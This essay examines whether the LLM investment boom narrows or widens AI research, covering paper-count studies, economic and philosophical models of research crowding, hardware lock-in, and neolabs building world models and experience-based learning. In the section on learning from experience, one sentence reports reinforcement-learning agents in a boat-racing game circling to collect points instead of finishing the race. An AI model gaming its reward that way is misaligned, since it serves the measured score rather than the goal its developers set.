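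Bekkerman and colleagues think the discipline is coalescing around deep learning and generative AI, and their ranking of its most common terms supports this view. Between 2015 and 2025, "language model" rose from 970th place to 28th, "deep learning" rose from 152nd to 31st, and "large language models" rose from outside the top thousand to 21st, while "data mining" fell from 85th to 239th.

But computer science is much wider than AI, so the average distance between its papers can fall without AI becoming narrower. Suppose two AI papers are typically 0.95 apart and every other pair of computer science papers is typically 0.985 apart, and these distances don't change. If AI grows from 20% to 70% of the discipline, the chance that a random pair consists of two AI papers rises from 4% to 49%. The average distance then falls from 0.984 to 0.968, which matches the observed decline. The distances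 and shares in this example are invented, but AI has grown much faster than the rest of computer science, so its growth probably explains some of the decline.

Papers can also share vocabulary because they share formatting. Distances between health science papers seemed to be shrinking too, but most of the decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and ethics approval. They did not do the same for computer science, where layouts have also converged. The share of papers following a standard order of seven sections rose from 1% to 19%. Reference lists have nearly doubled in length, and the full name of the NeurIPS conference, which appears mostly in citations, rose from the 107th most common term to the 15th. Papers with quite different ideas can share that term because they cite work from the same conference.

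### How many papers are about LLMs

*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to identify which of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences were related to LLMs, based on their titles and abstracts. The number of papers identified rose from 503 in 2019 to 2,027 in 2022 and 7,109 in 2024. By 2024 they made up more than 60% of papers at language conferences, about 20% at machine learning conferences and about 10% at computer vision conferences.

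Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five of the most prestigious conferences covering those three fields. They used a program to extract keywords from each paper, then counted the papers whose keywords included the phrase "language model". Subtracting these from the total gives the number of papers on everything else.

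| | All papers | "Language model" papers | Other papers | Share of other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | over 8,390 | over 96% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 11,177 | 92% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 16,080 | 81% |

Between 2023 and 2025 the share of other papers fell by 11 percentage points, while their number rose by 44%.

The keyword method misses a lot of LLM research, since a paper on "reasoning" or "agents" may not mention language models in its keywords. As a check, applying the shares that Xia and colleagues found to the five conferences in 2024 suggests about 3,700 LLM papers and 10,700 others. The non-LLM papers alone would outnumber all the papers that the same conferences accepted in 2022. Even if half the papers of 2025 were about LLMs, there would be 9,900 on other topics.

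Figures for a single conference or group of conferences can mislead, because researchers change where they publish. The main language-processing conferences grew from about 975 papers in 2015 to over 8,700 in 2025, according to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026). Over the same decade, the number of papers on language at general machine-learning conferences grew about twentyfold. Established language researchers sent a larger share of their work there after LLMs took off. In data from the machine-learning conferences alone, some of this growth would look like researchers switching to language from other subjects, when they had been working on language all along.

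### Why a smaller share can be a larger search

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 30% of them, or 300 people, work on something other than its main design. If the field grows to 50,000 researchers and that share falls to 5%, the number rises to 2,500. It rises because the field grew fiftyfold while the share fell to a sixth of what it was, and any growth of more than sixfold would have been enough.

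The second premise depends on how broadly researchers search, so it requires the larger number. A popular design can still deprive its rivals of resources, by making researchers more expensive to hire or in other ways that economic models of crowding suggest. But a fall in the rivals' share is not enough to show that this has happened.

Having more researchers working outside the main approach doesn't fully support the premise either. If a proper test of a design takes 200 people and the 2,500 researchers divide equally among 50 designs, each design has only 50 people and the field can't test any of them. The original 300 could have tested one design if they had all worked on it. Researchers have to spread out, but at least some designs need enough people for a proper test.

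The number of people needed to test a new design may also grow with the field. In 2012 a new design had to beat systems that a few academics could train, whereas today it has to look promising compared with LLMs that have had enormous amounts of compute and years of tuning. If a proper test now needs ten times as many people, 2,500 people can do less testing than 300 once could. This is the best reason for people who accept the second premise to worry about the share after all, because the resources needed for a convincing test depend partly on how much the field has already put into its preferred design. None of these studies measures those resources.

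### Topics are not designs

Most of the 16,080 other papers of 2025, such as those on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes or protecting the privacy of training data, are unrelated to finding an alternative to the LLM. Papers on different topics may also use exactly the same design, as when one applies LLMs to medicine and another applies them to robotics. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences, lists safety, agents and reasoning across text and images among the subjects that grew in 2020–2025. Much of that growth could be in research based on LLMs and would still count as diversity in an index of topics.

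Khanbayov and Kurban do give counts for a few topics that come closer to designs.

| Papers at the five conferences | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State space models | 3 | 11 | 42 |
| World models | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Diffusion models | 757 | 1,696 | 2,101 |

State space models are an alternative to the transformer. A transformer compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model processes the text in order while updating a compact summary, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. World models predict how an environment will change after an action, which lets a system plan by simulating the results, and JEPA is one attempt to build them. Diffusion models generate images and other data by gradually removing noise.

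All three have grown faster than the conferences as a whole, so the boom has not stopped new designs from attracting researchers. But state space models and world models together still account for only 82 of 19,800 papers, or 0.4%. Keyword counts also don't show whether a paper tested its design at a scale where it could compete with an LLM, and some papers on world models may use LLMs or transformers as components.

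Reinforcement learning is the hardest case to classify because the keyword can cover both David Silver's alternative to LLMs, learning from experience, and methods for improving LLMs. Khanbayov and Kurban count about 138 reinforcement learning papers in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025, with growth every year. Growth sped up in 2024 and 2025, when LLM developers were using reinforcement learning heavily, and Khanbayov and Kurban suspect that LLM research caused some of it.

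Small topics can grow quickly. Those that took off in the past, including LLMs and diffusion models, did so about two years after papers on them first appeared in any number. Predicting which topics will take off is difficult. Khanbayov and Kurban used data up to 2021 to identify early signs of growth, then looked for those signs in the topics of 2022. Of the 71 topics they flagged as likely to surge, only 19 had tripled by 2025. The 42 papers on state space models could be the start of the next paradigm, or the topic could already be close to its peak.

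Companies also leave much of their research unpublished. At the ten conferences that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, the share of papers acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suspect that companies were turning to other outlets, as OpenAI did with its report on GPT-4. A two-point fall is weak evidence of secrecy, though it fits with how rarely companies now release their training code. The field is narrower than its papers suggest if companies mostly hide improvements to LLMs, and broader if they mostly hide experiments with new architectures. Neolabs that work on other designs may hardly appear in the published record.

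Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of how many people work on a subject. The average computer science paper has more authors every year, and output in most regions has grown faster since 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues associate this acceleration with the use of LLMs. If each researcher now writes more papers, the 44% rise in papers on other subjects overstates the rise in people working on them.

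### Whether investment is the cause

The timing does not fit a simple account in which money narrows research. Topic diversity rose between 2012 and 2017, when investors were already moving into deep learning. Computer science papers were growing more alike well before ChatGPT, and did so slightly more slowly after 2022, as investment surged. Bekkerman and colleagues have only three years of data after that point, and the slowdown is not statistically significant in one of their checks. Research also takes time to respond to funding. Still, if investment in 2023–2025 had quickly and substantially narrowed computer science, the similarity between papers would probably have risen faster.

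The success of deep learning could explain most of these trends without any influence from investors. A method that works well in vision, language and robotics attracts researchers from all three, and their papers then use the same terms. The same success also attracts investment. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, and Khanbayov and Kurban decline to say what caused the growth they found.

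To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare researchers who were equally impressed by deep learning but had different access to money. Myers made this kind of comparison with medical grants, but none of these studies of AI papers did.

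## Why researchers and funders crowd onto one design

Several economists and philosophers have modeled what researchers would work on if they responded sensibly to costs, prizes and career incentives. In many of these models, too many people choose the most promising line of work even though nobody makes a mistake. This happens because each researcher considers what they stand to gain and ignores how their choice affects everyone else's chances.

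### Why the leading design is cheaper to work on

Getting the first version of a technology to work is expensive, and later versions cost much less. Klinger and colleagues write in their survey of the economics that companies then usually try several designs until one becomes dominant, and after that compete mainly on how efficiently they can produce it.

The fixed costs of developing LLMs include software that trains one model on thousands of chips, a cleaned-up copy of much of the internet, and staff who can fix problems in training runs. A company that has all this can test a small change to an LLM for little more than the price of the experiment, but it may have to build much of it again to give a very different design a fair test. Even if the company ignores the money it has already spent, the next LLM experiment will be cheaper than the first experiment on another design, so the company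 can make a sensible choice every year and still end up with the worse design.

A design also becomes more attractive as more people use it, because students learn the skills it needs and other companies make tools for it. This can make it too costly to switch to a better alternative, which economists call lock-in. Klinger and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where early military demand favoured the light water reactor, a design less suitable for civilian use.

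### The hardware lottery

Computer chips are probably AI's clearest case of lock-in. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning. Backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a neural network, dates from 1963, and researchers had reinvented it twice by 1988. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues combined it with convolutional networks, a type of network well suited to images. Most of the necessary components existed by then, but the field took roughly two more decades to widely accept deep networks.

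Hooker blames much of this delay on hardware. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which a computer can do quickly only by performing many multiplications at once. The general-purpose processors of the time handled instructions one after another and wasted much of their capacity moving data to and from memory. Most of the specialised machines engineers built in the 1980s were designed for Prolog and LISP, programming languages suited to AI systems that followed logical rules. The handful of chips designed for neural networks had too few customers to stay on the market.

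The solution was the GPU, a chip that companies had developed to draw video game graphics and that turned out to be good at multiplying grids of numbers. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Now that deep learning dominates, chip makers design for it. Google's TPU, for example, is built around the multiplications that neural networks need. Hooker's example of a design that such hardware may have held back is the capsule network, a computer vision design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to text diffusion, the use of diffusion models to write text. Chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect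 text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run.

It is hard to get a chip made for a new model design. In 2020, Hooker estimated that developing a chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years. Chip makers recover that money only if customers keep using the chip for more than three years, so they prefer designs that already have customers. Some young companies now raise a billion dollars, so the cost is less of an obstacle than it was, but the delay and the lack of software remain.

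Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks might have failed on any chip. Her argument applies to some alternatives much more than others. JEPA and Silver's reinforcement learning both use neural networks, so they can run on the chips that companies bought for LLMs. A system that worked more like a brain, with each connection adjusting itself locally, might not. Spending on data centres therefore makes designs that resemble LLMs easier to test, but helps much less with other designs.

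### Working on what pays now

A company choosing research projects also has to consider when the work will become profitable. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2012) starts with the example of the car industry, which devoted almost all its research to petrol vehicles until the 2000s, although it was widely known that alternatives would one day have a large market.

In Acemoglu's simplest example, a scientist divides a fixed amount of time between two technologies over two periods. One is already in use, so an improvement to it earns money immediately. The other may replace it in the second period, but somebody else may build on the scientist's improvement before then and take the profits.

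The risk that someone else will improve on the work discourages research on the other technology more than on the current one, because an improvement to the other technology can become obsolete before its first sale. A scientist who improves the current technology earns at least something before a rival overtakes it.

Acemoglu compares the scientist with a planner who also values what later inventors will build on the work. The table uses his equations with invented numbers. The second technology has an even chance of replacing the first. Each improvement raises a technology's quality by 20%, and the chance of improving a technology is the square root of the share of time spent on it.

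| Chance that somebody builds on the work | Time the scientist gives the current technology | Time the planner would give it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 96% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% | 88% |

The scientist and the planner make the same choice if nobody is going to build on the work. As follow-up work becomes more likely, the scientist favors the current technology more and the planner favors it slightly less. AI is a fast-moving field, so their choices could differ widely. A company that improves the LLM it sells can charge for the improvement within months, while the benefit of improving JEPA may go to whoever is ahead when JEPA becomes useful.

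Even the planner in this example spends nearly 90% of the time on the current technology. A heavy concentration on LLMs therefore does not by itself show that the field has gone wrong, since the best allocation could also be quite lopsided.

Acemoglu thinks differences among researchers partly correct this crowding. Some have skills that suit the less popular technology, some expect it to win, and others enjoy working on it. LeCun, who spent years on JEPA while the field moved to LLMs, is an example. A boom that brings in physicists and traders may add to these differences, though perhaps not by much if the newcomers all train by working on LLMs.

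### Crowding into the best problems

The scientist in Acemoglu's example neglects the future because other people will collect part of the reward. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) find that researchers crowd together even if inventors receive the full value of their inventions. They assume a fixed number of researchers, who choose among problems of known value and share the expected reward equally with everyone working on the same problem.

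Suppose two researchers can each work on a problem worth $150 million or one worth $100 million. One researcher has a 50% chance of solving either problem, and two working independently on the same problem have a 75% chance of solving it.

| | Both on the larger problem | One on each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to society | $112.5 million | $125 million |
| Expected reward on the larger problem | $56.25 million each | $75 million |
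| Expected reward on the smaller problem | – | $50 million |

Society does better if the two researchers work on different problems. But both stay on the larger one, because a researcher who moves to the smaller one expects $50 million instead of $56.25 million. Part of the second researcher's expected reward on the larger problem comes out of the first researcher's and adds nothing to the total.

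Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the losses become much larger over time. When somebody solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to spend resources switching to a new one, and crowding increases the number of people who have to switch. Researchers also rush to solve the best problems, whereas a planner would leave some for later. Patents don't help, because they reward whoever solves a problem but don't let anyone claim an unsolved one.

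This model fits the short run in AI fairly well because the supply of experienced researchers grows slowly. In the longer run, the popular area can be overcrowded while other areas still gain people. The model also covers problems with separate rewards, not different ways of reaching one goal such as AGI.

### Races to finish first

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that companies can choose research projects that are too cautious or too radical. They race towards easy inventions that are less valuable, and they also take on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value for themselves.

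Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that Bryan and Lemus assume researchers can switch projects at no cost and never duplicate one another's work. Under those assumptions, the whole field should work on the most valuable project until somebody finishes it, then move together to the next. Crowding is then harmless if it is on the right project. Hopenhayn and Squintani treat crowding itself as wasteful, and the difference comes largely from whether researchers on the same project hinder one another.

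Correcting the choice of project is difficult in either case. Bryan and Lemus show that a government would need to consider the inventions that companies could have made but did not. Patents and prizes do not account for those inventions. These policies may leave society worse off than no policy, according to an earlier version of the paper's abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution (2017).

More money can make the race worse. In *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied research on Covid-19, where a successful drug or vaccine was enormously valuable. High rewards increased the amount of research but also attracted more competitors, which shifted effort towards less promising projects that were quicker to finish.

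A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a company can finish a modest improvement in one year or a better design in three, and each competitor has a 10% chance per year of making either one worthless. With one competitor, the modest improvement has a 90% chance of surviving until it is finished, and the better design has a 73% chance. The better design is worth attempting if it is at least about 1.2 times as valuable as the modest improvement. With ten competitors, the chances fall to 35% and 4%, and the better design has to be about eight times as valuable.

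These numbers are invented, and AI competitors rarely make one another's work completely worthless. Still, in the four-premise argument, having more competitors is an advantage because they might try more designs. In this example, having more competitors gives each one less reason to try a slow design.

### Careers and benchmarks

Researchers with no product to sell still compete for jobs and places at conferences. One way to impress reviewers is to beat the best existing score on a benchmark, a standard test that many groups use. A new design often loses at first to a well-tuned LLM, so a student who needs several publications before graduating may sensibly choose to make a small improvement to the LLM instead.

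Klinger and colleagues cite concerns that pressure for record scores has encouraged "troubling trends" in AI research, but this doesn't establish how many people abandoned a new design because it scored poorly. Benchmarks can also help outsiders, because a sceptical reviewer finds it harder to dismiss a better score than an unfamiliar theory. Deep networks, for example, won over many sceptics by improving scores on ImageNet, a test of image recognition.

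Tenure gives professors some protection from this pressure, since someone with a permanent job can spend years on an unpopular idea. Hopenhayn and Squintani count the tenure system among the existing subsidies for research. Tenure protects fewer people if professors leave for companies, and it does not pay for chips.

### How scientists divide between methods

The models so far have mostly concerned different inventions. AGI is closer to a single goal that people try to reach by different methods. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asks how a scientific community should divide itself among such methods.

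The philosopher Kitcher imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can study it with X-rays or guess by building models. Everyone agrees that an individual has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays and never find the answer, because only model-building would have worked. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but the community would have done better if a few had chosen the less promising method. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift, which a handful of geologists continued to defend in the 1920s and 1930s despite apparently strong evidence against it.

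One of his formulas works well for an illustration with 100 researchers and two methods. If n people work on method A and m on method B, the chances of success are

A: 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.225(1 − e^(−m/20))

At most one method can succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. Method A is more likely to succeed for any given number of people, but each extra person adds less than the one before. The first 20 people give A a 38% chance. If 80 people are already working on it, another 20 add less than one percentage point.

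The best split is about 60 people on A and 40 on B, where an extra person would add as much to A as to B.

Kitcher then asks what selfish scientists would do. Suppose each member of the successful team is equally likely to win a prize. Each person's chance of winning is then the team's chance of success divided by its size, and people change teams until nobody can gain by moving.

| | People on A | People on B | Chance of success |
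|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, best split | 60 | 40 | 76% |
| 100 people, seeking credit | 81 | 19 | 73% |
| 100 people, all on A | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| 200 people, best split | 110 | 90 | 82% |
| 200 people, seeking credit | 149 | 51 | 81% |

When 81 people work on A, each has a 0.728% chance of winning the prize. Anyone who moved to B would have only a 0.711% chance, so nobody moves. But a move would help the community, because it would raise B's chance of success by about eight times as much as it lowered A's.

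Too many of the selfish scientists choose A, but they do only three percentage points worse than the best split and much better than a community in which everyone picks the more promising method. Some choose B out of ambition, because fewer people are competing for the prize there. Kitcher concludes that selfish motives can sometimes serve science better than purely intellectual ones.

Adding people helps too. If investment doubles the field to 200 researchers, B's share rises from 19% to about 26% and its team grows from 19 to 51. In this version of the model, such investment makes the search both larger and better balanced, as the second premise requires.

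### Does credit work this way?

The equal prize is a simplification. Scientists usually give most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, and little to those close behind. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), argues that this apparently harsh custom is useful because it leads scientists to divide themselves among research programmes in a way that benefits society. The custom works particularly well if a second discovery of the same thing adds little.

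In the worked example, people would settle at the best split of 60 and 40 if they earned credit according to how much they raised their team's chance of success. They settle at 81 and 19 because each member is rewarded for the team's average contribution, even the eighty-first member of team A, who has added almost nothing.

Unlike scientists, companies developing AI can be well rewarded without being first. OpenAI released the first widely popular chatbot, but Anthropic and Google also earn money from LLMs, and customers benefit from having several to choose from. If coming second pays well, a company can leave the risk of trying a new design to someone else and copy the design later. This weakens the incentive that led Kitcher's ambitious scientists to choose method B.

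The models are also fragile. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of Michael Weisberg's research, reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two of the main assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and found that the models behaved quite differently. They conclude that the models can't support the claim that the priority rule produces the best division of labour.

Kitcher's model assumes that scientists know each method's chance of success. Suppose the 100 researchers believe that B's highest possible chance is 11.25%, half its real value. The first person to move to B would expect a 0.55% chance of the prize, compared with 0.60% for staying on A. Nobody moves, and the group's chance of success falls from 73% to 60%. A moderate mistake about an unpopular method can therefore leave it with no researchers. Researchers can easily make that mistake about a design that nobody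 has tested properly, and they cannot discover it until somebody tests the design.

### When everyone should choose the same method

In the worked example, the first few people to work on a method achieve the most. Research on large AI systems may work the opposite way, because a design can look useless until somebody trains it with enough compute. Kitcher covers this case in a second version of his model, where progress on a method is slow until enough people work on it. If the community is too small to develop even one method fully, everyone should work on the better one.

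To see how this reverses the earlier result, suppose each researcher brings one unit of compute, and neither method achieves anything with 50 units or fewer. Above 50 units, each method's chances follow the same curves as before.

| Researchers | Chance of success if all choose A | Best split | Chance with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 100 on A, 0 on B | 55% |
| 200 | 60% | 110 on A, 90 on B | 76% |
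| 400 | 60% | 210 on A, 190 on B | 82% |

With 100 researchers, it is now best to put everyone on A. The 60/40 split that was best before would give only a 24% chance of success, because A would barely pass the minimum and B would not reach it. People who complain that the field has neglected other designs may be asking researchers to use compute on tests too small to show anything.

A field with 200 or more researchers is large enough to pursue both methods, so investment makes a wider search worthwhile. But the researchers may not spread out. One person who moves to B brings only one unit of compute and gains nothing, so nobody moves alone. Kitcher noticed the same problem in large communities and suggested that laboratories could solve it if a director moved a whole group at once.

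Even that works only if the rewards are high enough. With 200 people on A, each has a 0.30% chance of the prize, and moving to B as a group would give each member at most about 0.22%. With 400 people on A, each person's chance falls to 0.15%, and a laboratory that moved at least 61 people to B would improve their chances. Others would then have reason to follow until about 300 people were on A and 100 on B, and the field's chance of success would rise from 60% to 81%.

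In this example, doubling the field from 100 to 200 doesn't change which method people choose, but doubling it again makes it worthwhile for one large group to switch to another. The effect of investment on how widely researchers search could therefore be small for years and then change suddenly. The effect also depends on whether one organisation controls enough people and compute to make a serious attempt, which a thousand separate grants would not provide.

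### What researchers say about the crowding

Some well-known researchers think the field is crowded in this way. In a 2024 interview, Chollet said that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He said that in 2015 and 2016 perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, but that progress was faster because they explored more directions. He considers LLMs a detour from the path to AGI.

The thousandfold figure was a casual estimate, and his claim about progress is hard to test. He also gave the interview before much of the recent progress in LLMs from reinforcement learning. Anyone who doubts that LLMs lead to AGI would give that progress less weight, but by most practical measures the field has hardly slowed down.

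Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, says he left because the company no longer prioritised fundamental research on models that learn continuously from much less data, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. He thinks current architectures can still improve but will eventually need new breakthroughs. When the article appeared, he was seeking at least $500 million for his own company, which gave him a reason to emphasise what OpenAI was neglecting.

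By second-hand accounts, two other prominent researchers have had similar experiences. Andrej Karpathy wanted to do fundamental research when he returned to OpenAI in early 2023, but the company wanted him to work on products. He left about a year later, though not necessarily for that reason. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has complained that money for basic research is hard to find. His complaint is notable because he favors large-scale computing. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods using a lot of computation usually beat attempts to copy human thinking.

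These researchers know the field well, but those who are happy working on LLMs have less reason to give interviews about neglected alternatives. The complaints are also about priorities and relative shares of people and money. They don't show that other designs get fewer people or less money now than in 2016.

### Has the boom enlarged budgets for basic research?

There is a straightforward case that large-scale investment has brought AGI closer. Several rich companies are competing to build AGI, and each would pay a great deal for a better design. Without large revenues and investment, they could not afford extensive research of any kind. DeepMind alone has published thousands of papers on subjects including basic science and AI theory.

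On the other hand, a company can grow richer without spending more on basic research. Google merged its two AI laboratories in 2023 and gave products a higher priority, so DeepMind's fundamental research may have shrunk even as its total budget grew. Executives who expect LLMs to reach AGI within a year or two have little reason to fund a different design that would take at least three years to produce returns. They might fund some as insurance, but less if they are more confident in LLMs.

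The companies do not publish figures that would settle the matter. Even a complete budget would leave room for disagreement, because the same project, such as a new way for an LLM to keep learning after training, can count as basic research or as LLM development.

### Why the crowd may be in the right place

The popularity of LLMs may be a reasonable response to their success. Transformer reports that most leading researchers expect more data and compute to keep making models more powerful in the near future. As long as that continues, a company that moves its best people to an untested design gives up improvements it is fairly sure of getting.

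The worked example can show this too. Suppose A's chance of success rises steadily from zero to 60% as the number of people on it rises to 100, instead of leveling off, while B keeps its original curve. The best split is then 87 people on A and 13 on B, which gives a 63% chance of success, only slightly better than the 60% from putting everyone on A. People seeking equal credit would settle at 72 on A and 28 on B, which gives 60% and puts too many people on B, the less popular method.

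Whether too many people work on LLMs depends on how much each additional researcher adds. If ten thousand researchers are making nearly the same discoveries, moving some of them to other work would slow progress very little, but if each still makes a useful contribution, moving them could delay AGI. The success of scaling shows that additional compute still helps, but not whether additional researchers do.

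Large laboratories also have an advantage over Kitcher's individual scientists. A company that works on both methods benefits if either succeeds, so it has no reason to crowd its staff onto one of them. It also has enough compute to take a new method past the minimum. Competition can still push it towards quick results, but a laboratory with a comfortable income should be able to resist that better than a startup or a PhD student.

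Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build large models that simulate the world. Its Genie 3 turns a written description into an environment that a user or an AI agent can explore for a few minutes. Meta used V-JEPA 2, a version of LeCun's design, to control a robot that could move unfamiliar objects. Later in 2025, Meta hired Tim Brooks, who had led DeepMind's work on world simulation. Microsoft is developing models that generate video game environments as people play.

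OpenAI hired Shazeer to study new architectures, which suggests that it too sees some value in looking beyond the transformer, although a new architecture trained to predict text would still be an LLM. The other projects range from V-JEPA 2, which is very different from text prediction, to video generators that share much of their technology with existing products. Large laboratories probably explore designs similar to their current ones more than very different ones, for the same cost and hardware reasons that lead them to favour LLMs.

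Hassabis thinks the odds are about even that one or two big ideas are still missing, so he has good reason to look for them while continuing to scale LLMs. He has also said that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", in which case improving LLMs would be part of the search. Some people expect the laboratories to move many more researchers to other designs if scaling stops working. The companies' demonstrations and hires are public, but the companies don't currently disclose how much compute they give to designs other than LLMs.

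## The research companies funded to try other designs

Large AI companies disclose little about their work on other designs, but some researchers who wanted to do more of it have left and raised money elsewhere. Researchers founded 29 neolabs in two years and raised $23 billion for them, according to a count by The Economist cited in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, October 2026). Several of these companies intend to replace or revise the LLM, so they are the strongest evidence for the second premise.

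At most ten of the 29 companies had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often only for a research demonstration.

### What counts as a neolab

Other counts differ widely because there is no agreed definition of a neolab. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* reports more than 40 neolabs, with $40 billion raised over three years. Leonis Capital, another venture firm, counts 119 that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), but the firm's list includes companies that work on robotics or apply AI to science. As startup investors, both firms have some reason to make the category look large.

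A single company can also greatly change the total. *The Virgin Unicorns*, a column about AI laboratories worth over $1 billion with nothing to sell, lists twelve that have together raised more than $29 billion, including $16.2 billion raised by Project Prometheus. That company, whose co-chief executive is Jeff Bezos, aims to improve the manufacturing of cars, spacecraft and other hardware, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). It may need new kinds of AI for this, but its stated purpose is not to find a general architecture.

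Many other neolabs build on LLMs. The first product from Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion, helps customers fine-tune LLMs released by others (Fortune, 2026). Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build an open-source model, and Humans& raised $480 million for systems that help people collaborate. Investors have therefore given less than the full $23 billion to the search for other designs.

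Even the full amount is only about 3% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on capital investments in 2026. Most of that capital spending isn't for research, so the neolabs' share of research spending is probably higher. Anthropic's $65 billion round was nearly three times the neolabs' full amount. Still, the neolabs' money can pay for a lot of research by the standards of ten years ago. They raised almost as much per year as the total that American AI companies raised from venture investors in 2016, which was about $12 billion.

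### Predicting the world instead of text

LLMs are trained to reduce their average error over trillions of guesses at the next piece of text. LeCun argues that a system trained this way doesn't plan ahead and can't understand the complexities of the physical world. He founded AMI Labs to build one that can do both. The company was a month old and had 12 employees when it raised over $1 billion in March 2026, according to DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*.

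AMI Labs is developing world models along the lines of JEPA. Such a system has an encoder, f, which compresses what it observes into a list of numbers, and a predictor, g. Suppose a robot sees x, takes action a, and then sees y. Training reduces

error = ‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the description the system predicted and the description of what happened.

With this objective alone, the system can make perfect predictions without learning anything if its encoder gives every scene the same description. Developers therefore need an additional rule to keep the descriptions informative.

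Once trained, the robot can plan by running several possible actions through the predictor and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. So far this works only for fairly short, specific tasks. The most relevant result, in which a robot used V-JEPA 2 to move unfamiliar objects, came from Meta before AMI Labs existed.

Researchers outside LeCun's group have used the method too. Empirical Health, a small company, trained a JEPA model on 3 million person-days of data from wearable devices. The company's *20+ YC startups have recently published machine learning research* reports that the model beat established methods at several tests of predicting disease. This is not an independent assessment, because Empirical Health built the model, and success with heart rates is weak evidence about general intelligence.

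World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also works on world models but takes a different approach. It raised $1 billion in 2026 at a reported valuation of $5 billion. Its Real-Time Frame Model generates interactive video, which means predicting what a scene will look like. World Labs has acknowledged that the output of this kind of model is limited to "what a viewer would see, not what is". For example, a generated city can look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it.

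Oliver Cameron runs Odyssey, another world-model company, which raised $310 million. He told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. Improving them will take much more data, ideally first-person videos of ordinary tasks, which are much harder to collect than text. Startups now pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

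A separate design may not be necessary. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. But in a later study, transformers learned to give almost perfect driving directions in New York even though their internal map of the city contained impossible routes. Text prediction can therefore produce a world model, but perhaps not a reliable one.

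### Learning from experience

Ineffable Intelligence is the company for which David Silver raised over $1 billion to pursue reinforcement learning without human data. Its systems would act, receive rewards, and learn to choose actions that increase the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

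LLM developers apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned most of what it knows from text, whereas Silver wants reinforcement learning itself to produce the intelligence. His best evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned chess without studying human games and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. The same algorithm also mastered other games.

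Games suit this method well because the program can play millions of them against itself and the winner is always clear. A reward for running a hospital is harder to define. In an early OpenAI experiment, programs learning a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess also doesn't transfer to predicting how proteins fold. The hope is that the way it learned will transfer, but a billion dollars may not be enough to build environments as rich as the text that LLMs learn from.

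### Learning from less data

Flapping Airplanes estimates that current models need between 100,000 and a million times as much data as people do to learn the same thing. The Decoder reports that the company has considered new training objectives, and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, to narrow that gap. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. JEPA also uses gradient descent, so Flapping Airplanes could end up with the more radical design.

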